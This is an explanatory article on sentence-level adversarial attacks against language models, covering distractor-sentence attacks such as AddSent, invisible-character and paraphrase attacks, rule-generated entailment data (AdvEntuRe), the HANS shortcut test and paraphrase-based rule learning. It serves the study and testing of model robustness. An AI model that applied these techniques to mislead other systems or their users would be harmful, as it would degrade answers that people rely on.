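# Sentence-Level Adversarial Attacks on Language Models by Paraphrase and Syntax-Tree Transformation

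## What counts as a sentence-level adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine learning model's answer becomes wrong while the correct answer stays the same. The idea comes from image recognition, where noise too faint for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture. With text, an attacker can change single characters, swap words, or, in a sentence-level attack, reword a whole sentence or add a new one. Researchers use sentence-level attacks to find weaknesses in the model under attack, called the victim model, before its users do, and to produce extra training data. The best-known systems date from 2017 to 2020 and attacked small models built for one task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

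Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) give a short example in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. A question-answering model reads a paragraph about press coverage of several teachers and is asked "What has been the result of this publicity?" It correctly answers "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When "What has" is contracted to "What's", which doesn't change the meaning of the question, the model answers "teacher misconduct" instead.

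### The definition

Let *f* be the victim model and *x* an input whose correct label is *y*. A rewrite *x′* is an adversarial example if

- *f(x) = y*: the model is right on the original;
- *f(x′) ≠ y*: the model is wrong on the rewrite;
- a person who reads *x′* would still answer *y*.

The first line excludes inputs the model already gets wrong. The third is difficult because no program can evaluate it, and published definitions differ mainly in what they substitute for it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a general form with two parts, a goal function that is true when the attack has achieved its aim and a list of constraints on the pair *(x, x′)*. The constraints may concern meaning, grammar, the number of shared characters, or whether a reader would suspect tampering.

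Ribeiro and colleagues use a single constraint, sameness of meaning:

SEA(*x, x′*) = 1[ SemEq(*x, x′*) ∧ *f(x) ≠ f(x′)* ]

SemEq is 1 when the two sentences mean the same and 0 otherwise, and the whole expression is 1 when *x′* is a "semantically equivalent adversary". Taken literally, the formula also includes rewrites that turn a wrong answer into a right one, so their experiments used only inputs that the model had first answered correctly. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) instead require the change to preserve the label. The two requirements differ, though for many tasks nearly the same rewrites meet both.

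### Why text has no invisible change

An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can shift every number slightly, measure the total shift, and keep it too small for a person to notice. A picture that looks the same has the same correct label, so the altered image automatically satisfies the third line of the definition.

None of this carries over to wording. Even the smallest edit, a single character, is visible to a reader, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, but adding a second question mark to a question leaves its meaning unchanged. Character edits such as "What haL been" visibly damage the text. Word edits can be very slight, though a substitute that isn't quite equivalent can change the meaning. Morris and colleagues flipped a sentiment classifier's output from negative to positive by changing "film" to "films" in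 a dismissive review. Rewording a whole sentence is the most visible change. *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (2020) applies all three levels of edit to the same reading passages. It replaces a quarter of the characters with look-alikes, replaces a quarter of the words with near neighbours in a vector space, or runs the sentences through a paraphrasing system.

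In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) inserted invisible characters, swapped letters for identical-looking ones, and used hidden codes that reorder or delete text. One such change could significantly degrade vulnerable models, and three could disable most of them. These attacks alter the text's encoding but not its wording, and Boucher and colleagues recommend cleaning the input before it reaches the model. Ordinary misspellings are a disputed middle case. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) cites research in which people had little trouble reading words with jumbled inner letters, and notes that experts disagree about where noise becomes perceptible.

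*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates visual imperceptibility from semantic imperceptibility. Sentence-level attacks can only aim at the semantic kind, because the reader can see that the text is different. The claim that a rewrite preserves the meaning needs evidence for each rewrite, or at least for a sample of them.

### Meaning, label and entailment

Three conditions on a rewrite are easy to confuse: it has the same meaning as the original, it has the same task label, and its entailment relation to the original is known. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true. In the textual entailment task, a model labels each premise-hypothesis pair as *entails*, *contradicts* or *neutral*. Rewrites of the sentence "She drove home." can show how the three conditions differ.

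| Rewrite of "She drove home." | Task | Same meaning? | Same task label? | Relation known from the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Homeward drove she.", from a paraphrase model | Modern or archaic English? | Yes | No | No, the model guarantees nothing |
| "She drove back.", from a program that preserves only sentiment | Positive, negative or neutral sentiment? | No, "back" may be to the office | Yes, neutral | No |
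| "She did not drive home.", from a rule that inserts a negation | Did she drive home? | No | No | Yes, it contradicts the original |

The first row adapts a case from Morris and colleagues, who point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes its label if the task is to date the English. The last column needs the word "known" because a paraphrase model supplies only a sentence and perhaps a similarity score. Two sentences with the same meaning entail each other, but someone still has to check that the paraphrase has the same meaning. When a sound rule inserts a negation, the relation between the two sentences is known from the rule itself.

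Loose paraphrase does the most harm when the task is entailment. The premise "She drove home." entails the hypothesis "She drove." Many people would accept "She went home." as a paraphrase of the premise, but she may have walked. The correct label is then *neutral*, so a model that changes its answer to *neutral* has made no mistake.

### Rewriting, deriving a pair, appending

Researchers use the term "sentence-level attack" for three different operations on a text. One rewrites the input and keeps the original label, so *(x, y)* becomes *(x′, y)*, as in the semantically equivalent adversaries of Ribeiro and colleagues.

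Another method is to derive a new labelled pair. The original sentence becomes the premise, and a rule produces both the hypothesis and the label, as in ("She drove home.", "She did not drive home.", *contradicts*). This method does not use the old label, so the rewrite can contradict the original and the example is still valid.

An appended-sentence attack leaves the original text unchanged and adds a sentence to it. For a paragraph *p*, a question *q* and an answer *a*, the example *(p, q, a)* becomes *(p + s, q, a)*. The new sentence *s* need not paraphrase anything in the paragraph, but it must not contradict the correct answer.

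### Oversensitivity and overstability

The appended sentence comes from Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They considered paraphrase, the closest analogue to image noise, and set it aside because most edits to a sentence do change its meaning. Their test bed was SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a stretch of the paragraph. Their main attack, AddSent, builds a distracting sentence in four steps:

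1. It changes the question so that it asks something else, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with near neighbours in a vector space. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list covering 26 types. Here that is "Central Park".
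3. It joins the two into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each repair the grammar, and three others throw out versions that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

AddSent then tries each remaining sentence on the victim model and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. Across sixteen published models, the mean F1 score, which measures word overlap between the predicted and correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. For the four models that Jia and Liang studied closely, 96.6% of the failures were answers taken from the added sentence. In a hand check of 100 failures, only one added sentence contradicted the correct answer, and seven had minor grammatical errors.

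From this, Jia and Liang drew a distinction that later work kept. Image classifiers suffer from oversensitivity, where the answer changes though the meaning does not, while the reading models they tested suffer from overstability, where the answer stays the same though the meaning changes. For example, they compare a sentence saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 with one saying that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. The facts differ, but a model that matches keywords treats both as answers to a question about Tesla. The effect of question length is also consistent with overstability. Of the questions on which one model, the BiDAF ensemble, withstood the attack, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those on which it failed. A distractor made by changing one word of a short question shares few words with that question.

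The term "overstability" can be confusing, because an appended-sentence attack does change the model's final answer. The overstability is in the model's judgement that a sentence answers the question. The distinction between overstability and oversensitivity matters for testing, because a model that relied only on keywords could do very well on paraphrases that keep those keywords and still fail on AddSent. Rewriting attacks test for oversensitivity and provide little evidence about overstability.

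Appended sentences have also had smaller effects on newer models. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) added stock sentences, such as the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, to 225 mathematics problems. The error rate of DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting an error if any of three added sentences caused one. The cat remark probably contributed little to this increase. If the results follow the order in which the paper introduces the three sentences, it did not change R1's error rate, and the most effective addition was a question suggesting a wrong number, which a person might reasonably take as a hint. Additions can also easily make an example invalid by changing the problem's meaning. In an earlier stage of the same work, which tailored additions to individual problems, only 60%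 of the altered problems that R1 got wrong still had their original meaning.

### Two ways to draw a sentence

Several attacks operate on a sentence's grammatical structure, and they use two kinds of tree. A constituency parse divides the sentence into nested phrases. For "She drove home." it looks like this, with S for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, and PRP, VBD and NN for pronoun, past-tense verb and noun:

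```
              S
    +---------+---------+
    NP        VP        .
    |     +---+---+
    PRP   VBD     NP
    |     |       |
    She   drove   NN
                  |
                  home
```

The top two levels of the parse tree, `S → NP VP .`, form the parse template, a coarse description of the sentence's structure. SCPN, the paraphrasing system of Iyyer and colleagues, takes such a template as the target form for its output.

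A dependency tree has no phrases. It links each word to the word it depends on, with one word, usually the main verb, at the root:

```
              drove  (root)
    +---------+---------+
    She       home      .
    nsubj     advmod    punct
```

"She" is the subject of "drove" (nsubj), and "home" modifies "drove" (advmod). A parser that treats "home" as a noun, as the constituency parse above does, will label the link between "drove" and "home" differently. T3 (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) encodes a sentence along its dependency tree and alters the encoding.

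### Access, aims and measures

A white-box attack has access to the victim model's internals, such as its gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. A black-box attack has access only to the model's outputs, or reuses examples made for another model. Black-box attacks differ in how much access they need. AddSent needs a few answers from the victim. Its variant AddOneSent needs none, because it adds one approved sentence at random, yet it lowered the BiDAF ensemble's F1 from 80.0 to 46.9, compared with 34.2 for AddSent. AddAny assembles ten-word strings of gibberish by trial and error, which requires the victim's probabilities over many queries. It lowered the ensemble's F1 to 2.7, but strings tuned against a single Match-LSTM lowered it only to 60.9. AddSent sentences chosen against that Match-LSTM transferred much better, lowering the ensemble's F1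 to 39.1.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In one targeted attack, Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Donald Trump to a paragraph on a BBC series, and the victim model answered that Trump had ended the series.

The break rate is the share of originally correct examples for which at least one attempted rewrite makes the victim model wrong. It depends heavily on the number of rewrites tried. If each rewrite had an independent 5% chance of success, ten of them would break 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the examples. Break rates from different numbers of rewrites are therefore not comparable. The number of tries also affects human scores. Readers scored 92.6 F1 on Jia and Liang's original paragraphs, 89.2 under AddOneSent, which uses one version, and 79.5 under AddSent, which takes the worst of up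 to five.

Validity is the share of adversarial examples to which human readers still give the original label. It needs a baseline because readers sometimes disagree with the labels on unaltered text too. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people on the output of nine word-level attacks against sentiment classifiers. Readers gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. Validity ranged from 55.4% for two of the attacks to 87.5% for the best, on a task with two possible labels. Dyrmishi and colleagues separately measured naturalness, which is whether a text seems to come from a human writer, and readers marked 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-written.

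## Rule templates that carry an entailment label

Asking readers whether each rewrite keeps its label is slow. For textual entailment, it is faster to write rules that determine the label. *AdvEntuRe* (Kang, Khot and colleagues, 2018) takes a sentence from an existing dataset, replaces a word or inserts a negation, and outputs the old and new sentences as a labeled premise and hypothesis.

AdvEntuRe uses its new pairs as extra training data rather than to attack a finished model. Kang and colleagues began with errors made by the Decomposable Attention model, a small neural network that matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis. It labelled "The red box is in the blue box" as entailing "The blue box is in the red box", with a score of 92.1%, and "The dog did not eat all of the chickens" as entailing "The dog ate all of the chickens", with a score of only 56.5%. Kang and colleagues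 blamed the training data. By their count, only about 2% of examples in SNLI, a set of 570,000 entailment pairs that crowdworkers wrote from image captions, contain a negation such as "not".

### A rewrite and a label

Each AdvEntuRe generator consists of a partial function *f* and a label *g*. The function is partial because it applies only to sentences with a certain property, such as containing the word "car". Given such a sentence *s*, the generator outputs the triple (*s*, *f(s)*, *g*); otherwise it outputs nothing. For example, one rule with the label *entails* replaces "car" with its hypernym, or more general term, "vehicle". It turns "A man is driving the car" into the hypothesis "A man is driving the vehicle".

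| Source of the rule | Rewrite | Label for (original, rewrite) |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet, a hand-built database of word relations | Replace a noun or verb with a synonym or hypernym | entails |
| WordNet | Replace a noun or verb with an antonym | contradicts |
| PPDB, a large collection of paraphrases | Replace a word with a listed paraphrase | entails |
| SICK, an older entailment dataset | Repeat a replacement that separates two SICK sentences | the label of the SICK pair |
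| Written by hand | NEGATE: insert "not", "did not" or "do not" | contradicts |
| Three neural networks, one per label | Write a new sentence from the old one | the label of the network's training pairs |

The synonym and hypernym rules and the 24,273 PPDB paraphrases are supposed to preserve entailment, while the antonym rules and NEGATE produce contradictions. The 12,508 SICK patterns can produce entailment, contradiction or neutral labels. One of them turned "a dirt bike rider" into "a dirt bike man on yellow bike", with the label *neutral*.

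Entailment also runs in one direction, so a rule that replaces "car" with "vehicle" is sound but its reverse is not. Kang and colleagues seem to have included some rules that run the wrong way, since their sample WordNet rules include one from "car" to the narrower term "cabin car".

NEGATE adds "not" after a form of "be" and otherwise inserts "did not" or "do not", depending on the tense. For example, "A person crossed" becomes "A person did not cross". The result is sometimes ungrammatical, as in "a dirt bike rider do not catch some air". The contradiction label assumes that both sentences are about the same person, which is fair when they describe one photograph. Without that assumption, "A person is crossing" and "A person is not crossing" can both be true on a street with two people.

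The neural generators are sequence-to-sequence models, which take one sentence as input and generate another. Kang and colleagues trained a separate model on the *entails*, *contradicts* and *neutral* pairs, and gave every output the label of its generator, with no rule to support that label. Given a premise about a person on a horse jumping over a broken-down airplane, the *entails* model produced a sentence about the horse jumping over a rail, and the *neutral* model produced "a person is in a blue dog is in a park".

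### First-order and second-order pairs

Suppose the dataset contains the premise *p*, "A man is playing soccer", and the hypothesis *h*, "A man is playing a game", with the label *entails*. A rule replaces "man" with "person". Applied to each sentence separately, it gives two first-order pairs:

- "A man is playing soccer" entails "A person is playing soccer".
- "A man is playing a game" entails "A person is playing a game".

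Such a pair is easy for a classifier because its sentences differ by only a word or so. AdvEntuRe therefore also builds second-order pairs by combining a rewritten sentence with the other half of the original example. For example, it pairs the original premise "A man is playing soccer" with the rewritten hypothesis "A person is playing a game". Since *p* entails *h*, and *h* entails the rewritten *h*, the label is *entails*. If the rule is NEGATE, the rewritten hypothesis is "A man is not playing a game", and the label is *contradicts*.

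The other combination puts the rewritten premise first, as in "A person is playing soccer" and "A man is playing a game". The person may be a woman, so the pair is not an entailment. But we can't derive that from the two starting labels, which only establish that both sentences follow from *p*. Kang and colleagues leave the label undefined in such cases. Their full scheme follows.

| Label of (*p*, *h*) | Label of the rule | Label of (*p*, rewritten *h*) | Label of (rewritten *p*, *h*) |
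|---|---|---|---|
| entails | entails | entails | undefined |
| entails | contradicts | contradicts | undefined |
| entails | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| contradicts | entails | undefined | undefined |
| contradicts | contradicts | undefined | undefined |
| contradicts | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| neutral | entails | neutral | neutral |
| neutral | contradicts | neutral | neutral |
| neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |

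### Why the neutral labels are unreliable

In the third column, the *entails* and *contradicts* entries follow by logic, but the five *neutral* entries do not. For example, the premise could be "The dog is asleep on the sofa" and the hypothesis "The dog is asleep". The hypothesis does not include the dog's location, so it is neutral towards both "The dog is on the sofa" and "The dog is in the garden". The premise entails the first and contradicts the second, but the table gives *neutral* for both.

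The composition table's row for *neutral* followed by *entails* can give the wrong label, even with AdvEntuRe's example rule of replacing "car" with "vehicle". The premise "A man is driving a vehicle" is neutral towards the hypothesis "A man is driving a car", because he may be driving a truck. Applying the rule to the hypothesis makes it identical to the premise. The table still labels the pair *neutral*, so a classifier trained on it would learn that a sentence does not entail itself.

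Some of the neutral labels are sound. If a premise neither entails nor contradicts a hypothesis, the same is true of the hypothesis's exact negation, so the label for NEGATE in the eighth row of the third column is correct. The entry for *neutral* followed by *entails* in the last column is also sound, because anything that follows from the rewritten premise also follows from the original.

Kang and colleagues describe the third column as the "join" operation of natural logic, with two adjustments, and cite a survey by Icard and Moss (2014), *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*. Natural logic draws inferences from the words of a sentence without translating it into a formal language. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) defines seven possible relations between two expressions, including entailment in either direction, exclusion and independence. In its join table,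 entailment followed by independence can give entailment, exclusion or independence. AdvEntuRe's *neutral* is less definite than independence, since it also includes pairs in which the hypothesis entails the premise.

The single answer probably comes from a simplification that is reasonable elsewhere. MacCartney and Manning's program replaces every uncertain join with independence, which they chose because it is the least informative relation and loosely means ignorance. In a program that searches for proofs, the worst result is a missed conclusion. But if a training example is labelled *neutral*, training penalises the classifier for answering *entails*, even where *entails* is correct.

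Kang and colleagues report no human check of the generated labels, so the share of wrong labels is unknown. The problem happens not to affect their second dataset, SciTail, which has 27,000 pairs built from science exam questions and only two labels, *entails* and *neutral*. They used SciTail's *neutral* in place of *contradicts* and discarded all generated examples outside those two classes. The only second-order pairs left come from the first two rows of the table, where the labels are sound.

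### Context and word sense

The first-order rules are also flawed because they ignore the rest of the sentence. "A man is not driving a car" does not entail "A man is not driving a vehicle", but the "car" rule still labels the pair *entails*. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so the sentence about vehicles entails the one about cars. Kang and colleagues call their use of word lists "context-agnostic" and mention natural logic as a more robust alternative for later work.

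Natural logic handles context by giving each position in a sentence a polarity. Replacing a word with a more general one preserves entailment in an upward position, and replacing it with a more specific one does so in a downward position. "Not" reverses the polarity of what it applies to. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) describes the polarities that quantifiers assign. "Every" makes its noun downward and its verb phrase upward, "some" makes both upward, and "no" makes both downward. Two reversals cancel each other. In an example from MacCartney and Manning, "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes", because "without" and "nobody" each reverse the polarity of "pants".

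Their full method compares a premise with a hypothesis in four steps, illustrated here with "Stimpy is a cat" and "Stimpy is not a poodle":

1. Find a series of single edits from one sentence to the other. Here "cat" becomes "dog", then "not" goes in, then "dog" becomes "poodle".
2. Assign each edit a relation between words. "Cat" and "dog" exclude each other, "not" gives exact negation, and "poodle" is narrower than "dog".
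3. Adjust each relation for its context. Under "not", moving to a narrower word preserves truth, so "Stimpy is not a dog" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle".
4. Join the relations in order. Exclusion followed by negation gives entailment, and entailment followed by entailment gives entailment again.

Adding the third step to AdvEntuRe would repair the "car" rule. *MonaLog* (2019) describes a system that marks the polarity of each word before it replaces anything. From "All schoolgirls are on the train" it can derive the same sentence about happy schoolgirls, because "all" gives its noun downward polarity. Natural logic would also catch the problem with NEGATE and two pedestrians. When "some" quantifies the subject, negating the verb gives a weaker relation than contradiction under MacCartney and Manning's rules, in which at least one of the two sentences is true and both may be.

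This precision comes with lower coverage. MacCartney and Manning's program reached 70% accuracy on the single-premise problems of FraCaS, a hand-built logical test suite, and when it answered *entails* it was usually right. On a test with longer and more natural premises, where it only had to choose between entailment and non-entailment, its accuracy was 59%.

A different kind of error occurred when "a dirt bike rider catches some air" became "a dirt bike rider catches some atmosphere". WordNet lists "air" and "atmosphere" as synonyms in one sense, but "catching air" means leaving the ground in a jump. AdvEntuRe's check that both words are nouns doesn't catch this error. A polarity check wouldn't either, because the position is upward and the replacement would be correct if the words were synonyms here. MacCartney and Manning treat relations between words as an input to their method and note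 that some depend on judgements about word sense. Fixing this rule would require a program that recognises idioms and word senses.

The context error may do more harm in training than the other, because it reinforces a mistake that entailment models already tend to make. According to *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021), earlier work found that models trained on standard datasets treat nearly every context as upward and consistently give the opposite of the correct label under negation. A rule that replaces "car" with "vehicle" everywhere would add more training examples with the same mistake.

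### Training the classifier and the generators in turn

The word-replacement rules can apply to the training data in more than 17 million ways, so the generated examples could far outnumber the originals. Kang and colleagues therefore generate new pairs for each small batch. Their training loop resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and another learns to judge them, except that the aim is a good classifier rather than the usual good generator.

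1. Train the classifier and the three neural generators separately on the original data.
2. For each batch, pick three applicable rules at random per source and sentence, and apply them together with the neural generators.
3. Keep a sample of the new pairs with the same label proportions as the batch. The sample may be as large as the batch for SNLI and half as large for SciTail.
4. Update the classifier on the original and new pairs.
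5. Update the neural generators, using the negative of the classifier's loss, so that pairs the classifier gets wrong count as a success for the generator.
6. Repeat for 30 passes.

The rules have no adjustable parameters, so only the neural generators change in step 5. They receive one loss value for the whole batch, regardless of which sentences were hard, a limitation that Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The goal is also flawed, because every sentence from the *entails* generator is labeled *entails*. The generator can therefore increase the classifier's loss by writing a difficult entailed sentence or, more easily, by writing one that the premise doesn't entail.

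### Results by amount of data

The classifier was a Decomposable Attention model with added attention within each sentence. Its accuracy on the SNLI test set, in percent, depended on how much of the training data it saw:

| Share of SNLI | Classifier alone | With neural generators | With rules | With both, trained in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.68 | 58.35 | 60.45 | 59.33 |
| 10% | 75.03 | 75.66 | 77.11 | 76.03 |
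| 50% | 82.77 | 82.91 | 83.51 | 83.02 |
| 100% | 84.52 | 84.68 | 84.40 | 83.25 |

The rules add almost three points of accuracy with 1% of the SNLI training data, and the gain shrinks as the data grows. With all the data, the rules lower accuracy by 0.12 points, or about a dozen of the nearly 10,000 test pairs, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Turning the lexical resources into examples worked better than building them into the classifier's word vectors. The word-vector method scored below the plain classifier at every data size, with 57.04 at 1% and 84.14 at 100%.

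The results give less support to the alternating training. It did worse than the rules alone at every data size, and with the full data it fell more than a point below the classifier with no additions. Kang and colleagues still cite a separate test as support for the adversarial framework, because using the generators for all labels together worked better than using any one of them. But they say the generators were fixed whenever they ran without the rules, so that test is evidence for neural data augmentation and has no bearing on alternating training.

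On SciTail the gains were larger. Rules raised accuracy from 74.29 to about 79.0 with all the data. The neural generators also helped here, raising accuracy from 56.60 to 65.78 with 1% of the data (235 examples) and from 74.29 to 76.92 with all of it. Sound second-order labels may have contributed to the difference between the datasets, but SciTail is also far smaller than SNLI, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

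With 10% of SciTail's training data, NEGATE alone raised accuracy from 60.84 to 69.05. Kang and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on so little data relies on word overlap, and that NEGATE supplies non-entailed sentences with almost complete overlap. All the rules together reached only 64.16, less than any of the four sources alone. Kang and colleagues don't explain this. Their accuracy curves for SciTail fluctuate when the training sample is small, so the ranking of the individual rules is uncertain.

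NEGATE's other success was on the SNLI test examples that contain "not", "no", "never" or a word ending in "n't". Accuracy on these 201 examples rose from 76.64 to 82.74, a gain of about 12 examples. The classifier may have learned what negation means, or it may only have become less likely to predict *entails* when the input contains "not". NEGATE could teach this shortcut because it never produces a pair labelled *entails*, and the shortcut would raise accuracy because 159 of the 201 test examples have one of the other two labels. A breakdown by label would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't give one.

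### Reversing who did what to whom

NEGATE changes a word, but the failure with the red and blue boxes involved word order. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (Kim, Malon and Kadav, 2018) provides rules for testing word order. One rule turns an entailed hypothesis into the passive and keeps the label, so "A woman is using a large umbrella" becomes "A large umbrella is being used by a woman". Another then swaps the two participants, giving "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", and changes the label to *contradicts*. The rules skip verbs such as "meet" and "kiss" because the swapped sentence would still be true.

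Three models trained on ordinary SNLI got 81% to 84% of the passives right but only 1% to 5% of the reversals. This is overstability, since the meaning changed and the answer didn't. After training on both kinds of example, two of the models classified at least 98% of the reversals correctly. The third, the Decomposable Attention model, reached 50%, and its accuracy on the plain passives fell from 83% to 73%. In the form that Kim and colleagues used, this model ignores word order, so it couldn't have learned the difference from any amount of data. Kang and colleagues' version has attention within each sentence and may be less limited.

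The 98% is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier given only the hypothesis identified 96% of the reversals. A sentence in which an umbrella uses a woman is implausible even without the premise. Kim and colleagues therefore made a second set by swapping people's names. For example, the true sentence "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" became "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name". The hypothesis-only classifier got just 16% of these right. After retraining, the two models that had done well on the first set reached 62% and 75% on the second, though the test set had only 69 examples.

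### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses templates to build a test rather than training data. The test, HANS, checks whether an entailment model relies on one of three shortcuts. Each shortcut often gives the right answer but fails on sentences that are easy to generate. The last column gives the accuracy of BERT, a leading model at the time, on pairs where the shortcut fails, averaged over five templates per shortcut.

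| Shortcut | Pair that it wrongly accepts as entailment | BERT, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete phrase in the parse tree of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 16% |

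HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 examples each. The shortcut gives the correct answer, *entails*, in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the other half. The vocabulary avoids implausible combinations, such as an umbrella using a woman, and a model can't guess the label from the hypothesis alone. A model that always answers *entails* scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. All four models in the study came close to this pattern, although they scored well on MNLI, the large multi-genre dataset they were trained on. BERT got every simple subject-object swap wrong, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

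The separate scores on the two halves are therefore more informative than the overall score, because they show how far a model relies on the shortcuts. They don't estimate how often the model errs on ordinary text, where the shortcuts usually work. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. People find some HANS sentences hard too. Three linguists scored 97%, but crowdworkers scored 76%, even after the researchers excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. The crowdworkers' errors fell about equally on both halves, so the shortcuts probably don't explain them.

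Adding 30,000 template examples to MNLI brought most of the models to high scores on HANS. To test whether the models had merely memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the training data and tested on those. BERT did well on several, but it scored 0% on entailed passives such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". The training data still contained passives that were *not* entailed, and BERT had apparently learned to label passives in general as not entailed. Training on NEGATE examples could similarly teach a model to label sentences containing "not" as not entailed.

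### Recent models on HANS and related tests

The older kind of model still gets most non-entailed HANS examples wrong. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 52.4% on HANS overall and between 1% and 10% on the non-entailed examples for each shortcut. The paper's best correction method raised the overall score to 65.0%. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models that read only the text labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs *entails*, although that label is correct for only half of the pairs.

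Scores for models that answer from a prompt vary with model size and with the examples in the prompt. Google's small Gemma 3 1B model scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), even with worked examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reported that an older model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.61% without worked examples and 73.16% with several. *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 models of up to 405 billion parameters and found that HANS could still separate stronger models from weaker ones. None of these results comes from a frontier model of 2025 or 2026, and the Gemma score is a poor guide to how one would perform.

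The closest evidence on stronger models comes from tests of formal reasoning. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and asked whether each conclusion follows. The best models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 97% in both precision and recall. They judged the form of the argument even when the conclusion was implausible, while two small Llama models gave answers that matched the conclusion's plausibility more often than its validity. Syllogisms are a narrower test than HANS, but the best models' results on them contrast sharply with BERT's reliance on surface overlap.

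When a strong model does fail, it can err in the opposite direction. *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on queries about ontologies, which are formal descriptions of classes and their properties. In 99 of its 101 errors, the model answered "unknown" where the facts implied "no". In entailment terms, it labelled contradictions as *neutral*. Three other recent models rarely did this on a smaller set of queries, though their settings differed too much for a fair comparison.

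## Replacement rules learned from back-translated paraphrases

The rules in AdvEntuRe and HANS come from word lists or a researcher's guess about what a model will get wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues learn their rules from the victim model's mistakes. Their method paraphrases single inputs until the model's answer changes, identifies which words changed, and tries the same replacement on other inputs. The rules have no entailment label. Each one should preserve the input's meaning, and much of the work is checking whether it does.

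### Paraphrasing through other languages

Back-translation relies on the idea that two English sentences with the same French translation probably mean the same thing. A program translates a sentence into French, the pivot language, and then translates the result back into English. With only one pivot sentence, the paraphrase loses whatever the French leaves out. If "She drove home." becomes "Elle est rentrée à la maison", which means only that she went home, the program can't tell from the French that she drove.

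Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017), in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*, reduce this loss by using many translations at once. Their system chooses each English word from a weighted average over the pivot sentences *F₁* to *F_K*:

P(next word = *w*) = Σᵢ P(*Fᵢ* | *x*) · P(*w* | words so far, *Fᵢ*)

The system weights each pivot sentence by its probability as a translation of the original sentence *x*. With more than one pivot language, it averages the results across languages. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words gives P(*x′* | *x*), the probability of the whole paraphrase. On a set of short phrase pairs that people had rated for similarity, the correlation between this probability and the ratings rose from 0.29–0.34 with one pivot sentence to 0.46–0.53 with 200.

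Ribeiro and colleagues use Portuguese and French as pivot languages, with translation models they trained on 2 million and 1 million sentence pairs respectively. The same system generates the paraphrases and scores them. Because translation models learn to produce fluent English, they tend to assign a garbled sentence a low probability even if it contains the right words.

### The semantic score

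A natural next step would be to accept any paraphrase whose probability is high enough. But the probabilities of all possible paraphrases of a sentence add up to 1, so each one depends on how many good competitors it has. In the slides for their conference talk, Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with two short originals:

| Original | Output of the paraphraser | Probability | Semantic score |
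|---|---|---|---|
| Good movie | Good movie | 0.35 | 1 |
| Good movie | Good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Good movie | Great movie | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| good | good | 0.70 | 1 |
| good | great | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| good | excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Replacing "good" with "great" has a probability of 0.10 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, although it is the same substitution. "Good movie" simply has another excellent paraphrase, "Good film", that takes up a third of the total. The semantic score corrects for this by dividing by the probability that the paraphraser returns the original unchanged:

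S(*x, x′*) = min(1, P(*x′* | *x*) / P(*x* | *x*))

Both substitutions now score 0.29. The minimum caps the score at 1 in case a paraphrase is more probable than the original.

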